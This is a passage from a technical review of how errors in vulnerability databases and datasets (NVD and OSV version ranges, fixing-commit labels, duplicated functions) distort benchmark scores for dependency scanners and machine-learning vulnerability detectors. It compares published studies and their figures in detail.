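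| Tool | Entries found | Reports not in the key | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 961 | 326 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 948 | 931 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Dependency-Track | 907 | 322 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Snyk | 902 | 496 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| OSS Index | 614 | 237 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The tools differed even more within a single package system. For Java packages, Dependency-Track found every entry and OSS Index found 54%. For Python packages, Dependency-Track found 69% and Snyk found 95%.

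However, the 1,000 entries contain only 189 distinct CVE numbers, because the same flaw appears once for each affected release. One JavaScript package accounts for 200 entries. The team's significance tests treat every entry as separate evidence and count each one twice by including two identical runs. These problems probably don't explain the large gap between OSS Index and the others, but they make the smaller differences less certain than the tests indicate.

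When the team rebuilt the key 13 days later with the same settings, 32 entries had changed. Twenty of the changes came from one flaw in the JavaScript package vite replacing another across 20 releases. OSS Index detected the new flaw but not the old one, so its recall rose by two percentage points. Trivy found ten more Java entries although the Java part of the key was unchanged, which suggests that Trivy or its data had changed.

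A deeper problem is that the key treats OSV's answers as correct, though the team did not check them independently. Wherever an OSV range is wrong, a scanner that gives the right answer loses points. OSV would have perfect recall whatever its records contained. GitHub's advisories are among OSV's sources, so GitHub's high recall is partly agreement with its own data. The article also lists OSV as one of Trivy's sources, but says elsewhere that only Dependency-Track could have used OSV, and that this option was off.

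Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that they measure agreement with OSV, and they call the share of reports found in the key "overlap" instead of precision. They note that a report missing from the key may be a real flaw that OSV had not yet listed. Mismatches can also arise because their software, to keep the key at 1,000 entries, accepts only some of the flaws that OSV returns for a release. A scanner that repeated OSV's full answer could therefore be counted as raising false alarms. The overlap figures are a poor measure of how often the scanners are wrong, and the recall figures are useful mainly to someone who already trusts OSV.

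### What better matching can fix

Graders can avoid many false mismatches by checking aliases instead of comparing raw numbers. Aliases are other identifiers for the same flaw, which an OSV record can list, and they let a grader accept a GitHub number where the key has a CVE number. But people have to write the alias lists, and the lists contain errors too. For example, the March key probably counted one flaw twice for release 9.5.0 of Pillow, a Python image library. One entry had the number CVE-2023-4863. Another, PYSEC-2023-175, had no CVE number, although OSV had once linked it to CVE-2023-4863 and had since changed the link to CVE-2023-5129.

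Naming differences do not explain all disagreement between tools. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) examined scanners for containers (applications packaged with everything they need to run). CVE numbers identified 98% of the findings, so missing aliases can explain only a small part of the disagreement. Comparing only findings with CVE numbers, or only those with GitHub numbers, changed how much the tools agreed, but not consistently.

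A grader can also match by code location, by checking whether the report points to the function the maintainers fixed. This suits AI agents that read source code, since they may find a known flaw without knowing its number or the product's official name. But one function can contain two flaws, so a report about the wrong one may pass. Maintainers also sometimes repair a flaw by adding a check in a different function, so a correct report may fail. Matching by location requires the right fixing commit, which many records lack. It also can't show whether a disputed record describes a real flaw, or which type code is correct.

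## Wrong and ambiguous affected-version ranges

A record can name the right product and flaw but list the wrong releases. This is a serious error for a dependency scanner, whose whole task is to determine whether a given release has a flaw. The error can also spoil tests of detectors that read source code, if test builders use the listed range to choose an old release and then expect the detector to find the flaw in it.

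### How people write a range

In the NVD, a range consists of a CPE name and up to two bounds. The NVD's own example covers Oracle's MySQL from 5.5.0 to 5.5.43, inclusive. Other fields give bounds that exclude the named version, which suits a flaw fixed in that version. A range with only an upper bound covers every earlier release.

The CNA that writes the CVE record may know even less. ElectricNroff's comment on the CVE format, *cannot specify that a range includes at least one affected version*, cites a Microsoft SharePoint record that gives the affected version only as "unspecified".

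In OSV, a writer who doesn't know which release fixed a flaw can end the affected range with a "last affected" event instead of a "fixed" one, but Chang and Cox recommend "fixed" wherever possible because it is more precise. Suppose a library's maintainers release 2.1 and then 2.1.1, both with the same flaw, and fix it in 2.2. A range ending with "last affected 2.1" wrongly excludes 2.1.1, which would be included if the range ended with "fixed in 2.2".

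An OSV record can also list individual releases. A release counts as affected if it is in that list or in any of the ranges, so adding an exact list doesn't narrow a range that is too wide. Databases may keep extra details in their own fields, but these don't change which releases count as affected. If a database stores the last affected release only in such a field, the range has no upper end and covers all future releases too.

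Some software supports only part of the OSV format. The code that the programming language Go uses for OSV records supports "introduced" and "fixed" but not "last affected". *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), a project to merge GitHub's advisories with those of the security company Snyk, had to convert several ways of writing versions into one.

### Thirteen releases, six with the flaw

Suppose a library has 13 releases numbered below 2.2: 1.0 to 1.9, 1.9.1, 2.0 and 2.1. Release 1.6 introduces a flaw. The maintainers fix it in 2.2 and copy the fix to the older branch as 1.9.1, for users who can't yet move to version 2. Six releases therefore have the flaw: 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. But the range in the record is "before 2.2", which covers all 13.

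A perfect detector reports the six flawed releases, but the answer key lists 13, so the detector's measured recall is 6 out of 13, or 46%. A tool that reports every release numbered below 2.2, without looking at the code, gets 100% for both recall and precision, even though only 46% of its reports are right.

Other ways of writing the range cause different errors:

| Range in the record | Releases covered | Perfect detector's precision | Perfect detector's recall |
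|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.2 | 13 | 100% | 46% |
| Introduced in 1.6, fixed in 2.2 | 7 | 100% | 86% |
| Introduced in 1.6, fixed in 1.9.1, fixed in 2.2 | 4 | 67% | 100% |
| Only 2.1 | 1 | 17% | 100% |
| Introduced in 1.6, fixed in 1.9.1, introduced in 2.0, fixed in 2.2 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

Six of the seven wrong labels in the top row occur because the range has no starting version. A writer may leave it out because finding the first flawed release requires searching through years of code history.

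The seventh wrong label comes from the copied repair, known as a backport. In the third row, the writer knows about both repairs and still makes the record worse, because a program that reads the events in order switches to "safe" at 1.9.1 and nothing switches it back at 2.0. Ranges written in commits avoid this problem because they follow the code's history instead of its numbering. Release 2.0 doesn't descend from the commit that repaired 1.9.1, so that repair doesn't mark it as safe. But the writer has to find both fixing commits.

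Mandl and Mandl point out that backports can also leave the version number almost unchanged. If a Linux distributor fixes its own copy of 1.8 and still calls it 1.8, no range of version numbers can separate the fixed copy from the vulnerable original.

Forks, which are separate projects started from a copy of the code, have their own names, version numbers and commits. A fork of release 1.8 inherits the flaw, but the library's record doesn't cover the fork, so the grader may count a correct report as a false alarm.

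How much a wrong range affects a score depends on which releases the test includes. In the scanner test by Mandl and colleagues, one wrong OSV range could add several wrong entries to the answer key, but a range that starts too early is less likely to mislabel the recent releases they used. Tests that use the code from just before a fix avoid errors in where the range starts, though a build labeled as fixed may still contain the flaw.

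### Early checks of the NVD

In *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) examined 539 NVD records, as they stood in 2012, for versions 1 to 12 of Google's Chrome browser. On average, 99.5% of the flaws listed for a version were also listed for version 1. Chrome's developers seemed unlikely to have introduced almost all of these flaws in the first version. The source of the version ranges was also unclear, because NIST told the researchers that software makers supplied them, but the makers said they knew nothing about it.

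Nguyen and Massacci checked the ranges by finding the commit that fixed each flaw and searching every version for the lines it had removed or replaced. They could do this for only 167 records, mostly because the other fixes were in outside projects that Chrome includes. Their result differed from the NVD's range for 134 of the 167 records (80%). For example, one record listed versions 1 to 8, but the relevant code first appeared in version 3. Some ranges also included later versions that no longer contained the code. With the corrected ranges, the share of flaws dating from version 1 declined in later versions.

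The 80% figure includes any record that is wrong about even one version. For an individual version, about a quarter of the records that Nguyen and Massacci could check were wrong. They argue that the true error rate is higher, because their method tends to mark too many versions as flawed. But the method can also miss flawed versions. If a developer only reformatted a flawed line in version 5, the method would wrongly mark versions 1 to 4 as unaffected and count a correct NVD range as an error.

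Dong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports*, compared the affected versions in the NVD with those in other texts instead of code. They trained a neural network to extract product names and versions from CVE descriptions and from reports on five security websites, then ran it on texts covering 78,296 CVE numbers. About 60% of the texts gave exactly the same versions as the NVD. In about 90%, including the exact matches, one list contained every version in the other. Exact matches were much rarer for memory corruption (48%) than for SQL injection (over 75%).

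When texts list different affected versions for the same flaw, at least one text is wrong or incomplete, but the mismatch doesn't show which. The team therefore picked seven flaws with such mismatches at random and tested 185 releases by reading the code and running inputs, which took three researchers four months. They confirmed the flaws in 64 releases, including 12 that they say no earlier source had listed as affected.

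For poppler, a PDF library, the NVD listed 34 releases as affected, but only 16 had the flaw. For libsndfile, an audio library, it listed one release, but 11 had the flaw. For ImageMagick, an image-processing program, it listed only release 7.0.3.8, which did not have the flaw, and missed the seven releases that did. The team chose only mismatched cases, so these results can't be used to estimate an error rate for the NVD as a whole.

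Some texts were ambiguous. The CVE description of a flaw in the document converter latex2rtf gave the affected versions as "1.9.15 and possibly others", which could mean one release or 40. Testing found the flaw in just one. Other texts contained typing errors, such as 0.2.2 for 0.22. Combining the sources by majority vote removed some false versions but missed more real ones, while accepting every version that any source listed missed fewer real ones but let in more false ones.

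### Do ranges still start too early?

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide much newer evidence in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*. They took the latest tenth of the NVD records that linked to a fix as of April 2025 and kept those for C and C++ code. Three of the researchers then searched the history of 557 flaws by hand to find the commits that introduced them. In 85% of the records they compared, the NVD's range began before the first release that contained the introducing commit. The largest gap was 9,765 days, or nearly 27 years. According to the researchers, this happens because NVD staff usually know only the fixed version and cautiously mark every earlier version as affected.

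The 85% covers only flaws for which the team's own tool, D-SZZ, had found the correct introducing commit. That was about 405 of the 557 flaws (72.7%), and the team also left out a few recent records that had no version data yet. The rate among the flaws D-SZZ missed could be higher or lower, but even if none of the remaining ranges started too early, the share across all 557 flaws would still be around 60%.

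The hand-checked dates may contain errors too. If the researchers mistook a later rewrite for the original flaw, a correct NVD range would appear to start too early. The NVD's ranges were closer to the researchers' own for two well-managed projects that they checked separately, the text editor Vim and the network tool tcpdump.

The team reported 16 errors to the NVD, which confirmed and corrected all of them. This is strong evidence that those 16 records were wrong, but weaker evidence for the 85% figure, because the team chose which errors to report and had to document each one in detail.

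An older check by Bao and colleagues, cited in *VICBench* (2026), found wrong versions in the NVD for 99 of 172 flaws, or 58%. None of these percentages applies to the whole database, since each check used a particular group of flaws with public fixes. But given these results, it is unsafe to assume that NVD ranges are correct.

### Detectors and the original form of a flaw

Even when a range is correct, the flawed code can differ between the releases it covers. Developers may edit a function many times before anyone notices the flaw, but most training datasets contain only the version from just before the fix. Qi and colleagues trained six classifiers on this kind of data and tested them on 1,186 flawed functions from just before a fix. They also tested them on 266 functions from when the flaw first appeared, excluding any that had not changed since.

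| Classifier | Flaws found just before the fix | Flaws found in their original form |
|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 63.7% | 3.0% |
| ReVeal | 36.9% | 29.7% |
| CodeBERT | 14.4% | 16.5% |
| PDBERT | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Devign | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| VulBERTa | 5.9% | 5.6% |

LineVul, which had learned label errors in the study by Croft and colleagues, found only eight of the 266 original flaws. The other differences are much smaller, and two classifiers did slightly better on the original code. All 266 functions had changed before the fix, so a test that included unchanged functions would show a smaller drop for LineVul.

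Adding early versions to the training data raised LineVul's recall on original flaws to 24.1%, but its overall precision fell from 93.1% to 31.5%. Wrong labels may have contributed to the drop, because D-SZZ selected the early versions automatically and most of the commits it identifies are wrong. These classifiers are small and fairly old, so the results are weak evidence about AI agents that can read a whole code base.

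If a detector fails on an old release, the affected-version range may be wrong, or the detector may not recognize the older form of the flaw. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Tracing and matching

Checking ranges by hand is slow, so researchers have built tools to do it from the fixing commit. Most use either tracing or matching.

Tracing tools work backwards through the code's history. Many are variants of SZZ, a method named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. A basic version finds the commit that last changed each line the fix deleted or replaced. It picks one of these commits as the one that introduced the vulnerability, then marks as affected every release that contains that commit but not the fix.

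This works if the last person to change the line also created the flaw. But if someone had only reformatted the line in release 1.8 of the invented library, the tool would stop there and wrongly mark 1.6 and 1.7 as unaffected. *VICBench* describes a real flaw, CVE-2021-44878, that dates from 2016, though developers reorganized the code in 2018. A tool that stops at the reorganization misses two years of flawed releases. A tool that searches further back may go past the true origin and mark unaffected releases as flawed.

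Fixes that only add code are especially difficult. If a developer repairs a flaw by inserting a missing length check, for example, the tool has no old line to trace. Some tools then give no answer, while others trace the neighboring lines, which may have been written at a different time for unrelated reasons. D-SZZ identifies the variable that the new check tests, finds a nearby statement that uses it, and traces that statement. On the 557 recent flaws, D-SZZ found 72.7% of the introducing commits, compared with 59.1% for an older tool called V-SZZ, but it also returned about five wrong commits for every two correct ones.

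Matching tools turn the flawed code, and sometimes the repaired code, into a pattern and search every release for it, without using the version history. This can work on separate branches and forks, but it fails if developers have rewritten the code enough to break the match. It can also flag similar code that has no flaw. Tracing and matching are both less reliable when a fixing commit contains unrelated edits, because the tool may trace or match those instead.

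### Twelve tools and 1,128 flaws

*Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these tools. It covers 1,128 flaws fixed between 2020 and 2024 in nine C and C++ projects. Of these flaws, 717 are from the Linux kernel.

Two annotators, each with eight years of experience, read the descriptions, reports and fixes, identified the flawed statements, and traced them to the commit that introduced them. They then labeled every release between that commit and the fix as affected, for a total of 59,187 releases. Each flaw took about half an hour. They initially disagreed on 134 flaws, or 11.9%, and a third annotator helped settle these. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83. This is high, but two people who follow the same procedure can make the same mistake.

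The strictest measure in the comparison is the share of flaws for which a tool lists exactly the right releases. Precision, recall and F1 count each release separately.

| Tool | Method | Exactly right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCCFinder | Tracing | 44.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| Lifetime | Tracing | 44.8% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 77.8% |
| V-SZZ | Tracing | 41.5% | 74.5% | 79.4% | 76.8% |
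| SEM-SZZ | Tracing | 41.0% | 85.8% | 63.9% | 73.2% |
| LLM4SZZ | Tracing | 40.7% | 80.4% | 65.7% | 72.3% |
| ReDeBug | Matching | 37.0% | 90.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |
| FIRE | Matching | 36.0% | 89.3% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| MOVERY | Matching | 33.2% | 77.7% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| V1SCAN | Matching | 28.9% | 92.3% | 54.9% | 68.8% |
| VUDDY | Matching | 21.5% | 94.2% | 33.4% | 49.3% |
| TC-SZZ | Tracing | 17.3% | 59.3% | 59.9% | 59.6% |
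| VULTURE | Matching | 3.9% | 36.2% | 52.6% | 42.9% |

Even the best tool gave a wrong list for more than half of the flaws, and every tool missed at least one affected release for more than 30% of them. The F1 scores are higher because they count partly correct lists as partly right. They also weight the projects differently. ImageMagick accounts for 6% of the flaws but 21% of the affected releases, while Linux accounts for 64% of the flaws and 29% of the releases.

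Chen and colleagues examined 100 flaws to find where the tracing tools went wrong. The simple rules that most of these tools use picked the wrong statements in 49 cases. LLM4SZZ, which uses a language model for this step, picked the wrong ones in 28. For 30 flaws, a tool had to go back through more than one earlier change to reach the origin, which most tracing tools don't do.

Fixes that only added code made up 21% of the 1,542 fixes in the dataset, and the tracing tools' F1 scores fell by more than ten points on them. Most tools also did much worse on projects with several branches. Backports are hard to recognize because developers often adapt them to the older code. In earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, only 9.37% of fixes were textually identical across branches.

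Combining tools helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues built a new tracing tool from the best parts of the existing ones, and it got 50.7% of the lists exactly right. A majority vote of five tools, including the new one, did best, at 55.0%. This figure is probably a little too high, because the team tried all 502 groups of three, five, seven or nine out of ten tools and chose the winner on the same flaws it used for scoring. Repairing the NVD's ranges with these tools would still produce many wrong lists.

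### Does the answer key favor tracing?

On average, the tracing tools in this comparison got 38.4% of the lists exactly right, and the matching tools got 26.7%. But the annotators also built the answer key by tracing, following the procedure developed for V-SZZ. They made the same assumption as the tracing tools, that a release has the flaw if it comes after the introducing commit and before the fix.

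That assumption can fail if developers remove the flawed function in one release and restore it in the next. A matching tool that correctly marks the release without the function as unaffected would lose the point for the whole flaw, while a tracing tool that repeats the answer key's mistake would keep it. Shared mistakes are therefore a problem here too, even though people made the labels.

The advantage may be limited. The annotators used their own judgment to find the flawed statements, the step where the tools most often fail. V-SZZ came third, although the key follows its procedure, and three matching tools had about the same F1 as LLM4SZZ. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that all twelve tools are unreliable than that tracing is better.

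Running the releases would give an independent check, but at the pace Dong and colleagues worked, three researchers would need more than a century to test the 59,187 affected releases alone. Testing a random sample would be more realistic.

### Results with newer language models

The version of LLM4SZZ in this comparison used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. *MAS-SZZ* (2026) tests a multi-agent system based on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system had to find the commits that introduced vulnerabilities, which is harder than finding affected releases because one release may contain hundreds of commits. Its F1 scores on three datasets were 0.74, 0.58 and 0.38. In relative terms, it beat the best older tool by only 4% and 2% on the first two datasets and by 65% on the third, where the older tool's score was very low.

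Qi and colleagues tested LLMBisect, another language-model system, using GPT-5-mini. Its F1 was 66% on a Linux dataset but only 31% to 49% on their three hand-checked datasets. The Linux score is a poor guide to its skill because the commit messages in that dataset name the commit that introduced the vulnerability, so the model could find the answer in its input.

*VICBench* reports a score of 89.3% for its own agent, compared with 40.1% for LLM4SZZ and 33.3% for V-SZZ, though V-SZZ ran on only 40 of the 100 flaws. However, the agent helped create the answer key, so any mistakes the human reviewers missed would count in its favor. *VICBench* warns against treating the score as an independent evaluation.

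D-SZZ does not use a language model, and its accuracy depends heavily on the task. On Vim, its F1 was 75.6% for identifying introducing commits and 94.7% for identifying affected releases. In one case it picked a commit made two days after the correct one, but both were in the same release. The higher figure may also be inflated. Qi and colleagues say they collected every release that contains the introducing commit, but they don't mention removing those that also contain the fix. If those releases stayed in, they were easy matches for every tool.

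## Mislabelled code drawn from fixing commits

Tests that show a detector one function at a time avoid the problem of version ranges. Their builders take the labels from the fixing commit instead, so the accuracy of the labels depends on whether the builders found the right commit and on what else the maintainers changed in it.

Suppose the maintainers of the imaginary image library fix its flaw by adding a length check to one function. The check needs the size of the memory block, so they edit two other functions to pass that size along. In the same commit, they fix the indentation of a fourth function and rename a variable in a fifth. A test builder follows the link in the CVE record and labels the old versions of all five functions "flawed". The builder labels the new versions "safe", along with the untouched functions in the same files. Only the function that lacked the length check was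 actually flawed, so a perfect detector would report one of the five "flawed" functions and get a recall of 20%.

The untouched functions can cause the opposite error, since some may contain flaws that nobody has listed.

### Finding the commit

Some dataset builders look for fixing commits without using CVE records. The Devign dataset contains functions from the video software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. Its builders searched commit messages for security-related words and then had people check the results. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) reviewed 100 functions labeled flawed in each of three C and C++ datasets: Devign, Big-Vul and the newer DiverseVul. They found 50 wrong labels in the Devign sample, 27 of which came from picking the wrong commit.

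Starting from CVE records helps, but their links can also be wrong. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined all 1,646 NVD records that linked to more than one open-source patch as of May 2025. In 127 of them, the links included a commit that introduced a flaw as well as one that fixed it. The NVD has no separate tag for introducing commits, so a script may treat both as fixes. It would then label the sound code before the introducing commit as flawed and the flawed code after it as safe. The study also found that 5.8% of the records linked to commits unrelated to the repair, such as changes to a README file.

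Correcting a wrong patch link takes someone's time. A user told the maintainer that one of the two patches listed for CVE-2022-2522 was the wrong one. The maintainer named the right commit but showed no interest in updating the record, replying, "I only care about fixing problems", and the wrong link stayed.

These rates apply only to records with several patches. Another 23,467 records linked to a single open-source patch, and the study did not check how many of those links were wrong.

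### Edits that accompany a fix

The right commit can still produce wrong labels, as in the example with five functions. Risse and colleagues sorted the wrong labels they found by cause:

| Dataset | Wrong commit | Edits needed to support the fix | Unrelated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 21% | 48% | 31% |
| Devign | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| DiverseVul | 3% | 66% | 31% |

Supporting edits, such as passing a new value to the repaired function, are necessary for the repair, but the functions that contain them were not the source of the flaw. Unrelated edits include new comments and changes in spacing.

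The share of bad labels due to each cause is uncertain. Croft and colleagues attributed 47% of the bad labels they found in Big-Vul to commits wrongly identified as fixes. That is more than twice the share in the table, but it is based on only 32 bad labels.

Some of these errors are easy to remove. *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in its own dataset and 50 from three older datasets. In 4% of the first group and 6% of the second, the commit had changed only spaces in the function. A script can detect this by removing spaces and line breaks before comparing the old and new versions.

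### Repairs that take several commits

Maintainers often need more than one commit to fix a flaw. Among the 1,646 records that Qi, Li and Wang examined, 830 had separate patches for different branches or projects. In 641, the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug. A record could fall into more than one group.

An incomplete fix can give the same code contradictory labels. CVE-2012-0038 concerns a file system in the Linux kernel. The developers added a limit on a number read from disk, but they had stored the number in a format that let some values get past the limit. They changed the format 18 days later. A dataset builder who uses both commits labels the code between them "safe", because it follows the first fix, and also "flawed", because it precedes the second. A builder who uses only the first commit wrongly labels that code "safe".

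Records with an incomplete or faulty first patch make up at most 3% of the 25,113 NVD records with open-source patches, so faulty first patches are a smaller known source of error than supporting and unrelated edits. But the count includes only cases where somebody noticed the problem and linked the later patch.

The team also trained older classifiers on flaws repaired in a single commit and tested them on 738 functions labeled as still flawed after an incomplete fix. CodeBERT's recall was 38.5% on ordinary flaws but 10.2% on these, and UniXcoder's fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. Their accuracy on this test was about 45%, close to the 43% that a classifier would have scored by calling every function safe. It was low mainly because they rarely reported a flaw. The labels are also uncertain because they come from the same before-and-after rule, which may have counted some functions as flawed when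 the final patch merely tidied them.

### Functions that depend on their callers

Even when the commit is the right one and contains no unrelated edits, a single function may not contain enough information to tell whether it is flawed. For example, the function in the record for CVE-2021-29599, from the machine-learning software TensorFlow, divides by a number it receives from elsewhere. It crashes if that number is zero, which can happen only if the code that calls it allows zero.

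Risse and colleagues reviewed 300 functions and found that 151 really were flawed. In every case, the two reviewers needed information from outside the function to be sure, most often the code of another function or the values that callers pass in. They also took 90 functions labeled safe and tried to invent a surrounding program in which each would be flawed, and they succeeded for 82.

This standard is strict because it requires a reviewer to be certain. A classifier only has to estimate which functions are more likely to be flawed, and a missing check is evidence of a flaw even if a caller might perform the check. The result limits how accurate a detector can be on such a test, but it doesn't show that the detector has learned nothing about flaws.

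However, the same study shows that a high score may require no such learning. A simple classifier in the study, trained only on how often each word appears in a function, had an F1 of 86% on Big-Vul, compared with 96% for the best published classifier. On Devign its F1 was 62%, compared with 68%, but F1 is a poor measure there because nearly half the functions are labeled flawed, so a detector that reported every function would get about 65%. On DiverseVul its F1 was only 11%, compared with 48%, so the better classifier must have used more than word counts.

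*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reported a similar result on a newer benchmark. A classifier that used only simple measurements of the code had an F1 of 20.3%, and the best language model, fine-tuned on the task, had 20.7%. General-purpose language models did worse than both. Random guessing would give about 4%.

The problem affects much of the older research. Risse and colleagues found 81 papers on machine-learning detectors in leading venues from 2020 to 2024, and 88% of them tested whether a detector could classify a single function.

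### How many labels are wrong?

Croft and colleagues found that 20% of the "flawed" labels they sampled from Devign were wrong, as were 46% of those from Big-Vul and 71% of those from D2A. Unlike the others, D2A takes its labels from a static analysis tool, which looks for suspicious code without running it. If a warning disappears after a bug fix, D2A labels the code before the fix as flawed. More than 97% of the warnings in D2A are from the tool's least reliable class.

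Other teams found much higher error rates in the same datasets. The table gives the share of "flawed" labels that each team considered correct, including results from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | *DiverseVul* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 54% | 39% | 25% | – |
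| Devign | 80% | 47% | – | 24% |
| D2A | 29% | – | – | – |
| DiverseVul | – | 65% | 60% | – |
| CrossVul | – | – | 48% | – |
| CVEfixes | – | – | 52% | – |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a flawed function. Croft and colleagues accepted some functions that merely call a flawed one, and they gave ambiguous labels the benefit of the doubt. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that was the source of the flaw. The reviewers for DiverseVul also rejected a label if the flaw was spread over several functions and nobody could recognize it from one alone. Risse and colleagues suggest the results also differ because the 80% for Devign includes functions labeled safe. However, Croft and colleagues checked only functions labeled flawed.

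The estimate of label accuracy for CVEfixes, a dataset that links CVE records to their fixes, is the least certain. Ding and colleagues list it as 51.7% and cite the check in DiverseVul as the source. That check drew 50 functions from CVEfixes, Big-Vul and CrossVul combined, and some belonged to more than one of these datasets. The published percentages imply that 29 came from CVEfixes and that 15 of those were labelled correctly. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 34% and 69%. Three of the 14 rejected labels concerned flaws spread over several functions. A more lenient reviewer might have accepted those three, which would raise the rate to 62%.

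### Copies in the training data

Duplicates can raise a classifier's score even when every label is right. If the same function appears in both the training and test data, the classifier can reproduce the label it memorized during training.

Croft and colleagues looked for functions that were nearly identical to another function with the same label. They then removed near-copies of test functions from LineVul's data and measured the change in LineVul's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guesses.

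| Dataset | Functions with a near-copy | MCC with copies | MCC without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| Big-Vul | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| D2A | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |

The paper's summary gives the range of duplication as 17% to 99%, which leaves out Devign's 10%. Its often-quoted performance drop of "up to 82%" refers only to D2A, where LineVul's recall fell from 63% to 5%. D2A repeats a function each time the analysis tool flags a different line in it, so each distinct function has 57 copies on average. Removing the copies made almost no difference on Big-Vul.

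Duplicates also inflated the measured performance of VulRepair, a model that writes repairs for flawed functions. A repair counts as correct only if it exactly matches the maintainers' own. VulRepair's developers reported a success rate of 44%. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) repeated the test with six training runs and got an average of 40%. They found that 796 of the 1,615 distinct test examples were also in the training data. Removing these from the training data lowered the success rate to 9%, and removing them from the test instead lowered it to 13%. The 9% figure is lower partly because the model had fewer examples to learn from.

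If VulRepair originally did about as well on unseen examples as it did in the second experiment, it must have repaired roughly two-thirds of the examples it had seen. Removing the duplicates from the training data also moved UniXcoder from the highest success rate of the four models to the lowest.

Duplication, not label error, therefore caused the fall from 44% to 9% or 13%. Yadav and Wilson separately checked the labels of 68 test examples covering eight types of flaw and found that only 30 had the right type. They did not measure how VulRepair performed on those 30. They also tested VulRepair without examples whose code appeared under different type codes, and its success rate fell further, to 7% or 10%. But the excluded examples were also copies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of label error from that of duplication.

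Nie, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* that label errors lowered the average F1 of common detectors by 20.7% in the worst case, and that two methods of cleaning the data raised performance by 10.4% on average. Because the first figure is a worst case and the second is an average, comparing them doesn't show how much of the loss cleaning recovers.

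Label errors can also raise scores, as in the experiment where correcting the test labels lowered LineVul's precision. Duplicate code makes this more likely, because a classifier that memorized a wrong label in training is scored as correct when it repeats that label on a copy in the test set.

Removing copies doesn't make the test data fully independent of the training data, because functions from one project often resemble each other. In *DiverseVul*, the NatGen classifier had an F1 of 47% when functions were split at random between training and test sets, but 9% on projects it had not seen in training. Some of this gap is probably because unfamiliar projects are harder to analyse.

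### PrimeVul and later models

Ding and colleagues tried to fix several of these problems in a dataset called PrimeVul. They combined four earlier datasets, including Big-Vul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, but kept a "flawed" label only if it met one of two rules. The first rule required the function to be the only one that the commit changed. The second required the NVD's description to name the function, or to name its file when the commit changed no other function in that file. The team checked samples by hand and found that 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were right.

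They also removed duplicate functions and split the rest by date. The oldest 80% went into the training set, the next 10% into a tuning set and the newest 10% into the test set. Functions from the same commit stayed in the same set. A random split can put the repaired version of a function in the training set and its older, flawed version in the test set, so a classifier may learn from code that did not exist when the test code was written.

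The best-known result concerns StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 68.3% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 3.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% |

The drop in F1 from 68% to 3% reflects both a new test and training on different data. The drop to 18% is a fairer comparison, but it still has several causes. Flawed functions make up only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test data, a smaller share than in Big-Vul, which lowers precision and therefore F1. A rough calculation from StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 on Big-Vul suggests that this alone would have lowered its F1 to about 56%. Better labels, fewer copies, the split by date and the choice of functions must account for most of the rest, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

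PrimeVul also has a harder test, made of pairs. The detector classifies a vulnerable function and its repaired version separately, and gets credit only if both labels are correct. StarCoder2 got 2.3% of the pairs right, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips, and labelled both functions safe in 88% of the pairs.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compares these 2024 results, in which GPT-4 got 12.9% of the pairs right, with later ones. In 2025, VulTrial, a system of four agents using GPT-4o, got 18.6% on a set of 435 pairs. In the 2026 paper's own tests, models scored between 7% and 18%, and one with only 8 billion parameters got 17%. The exception is a multi-agent system by Wang and Huang (2026) that first writes a description of what the code is supposed to do. It got 64% of the same 435 pairs right. Since roughly one in ten PrimeVul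 labels is wrong, a perfect detector might score only about 90%.

The paper argues that differences in these scores mostly reflect how often a model reports a flaw. Even a detector with no skill can raise its score by reporting more flaws. If it guesses independently for each function and reports a flaw in a share *r* of them, it gets *r*(1 − *r*) of the pairs right, so it scores 9% when it reports 10% of functions and 25% when it reports half.

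Low scores on these pairs are also weak evidence about what AI agents can do in practice. The usual test leaves out the callers that a reviewer would want to read, while an agent can search the whole program. High scores are weak evidence too, because a recent model may have been trained on the public fixes. Qi, Li and Wang left large language models out of their tests for this reason.

### Cleaning by rules, with language models or by hand

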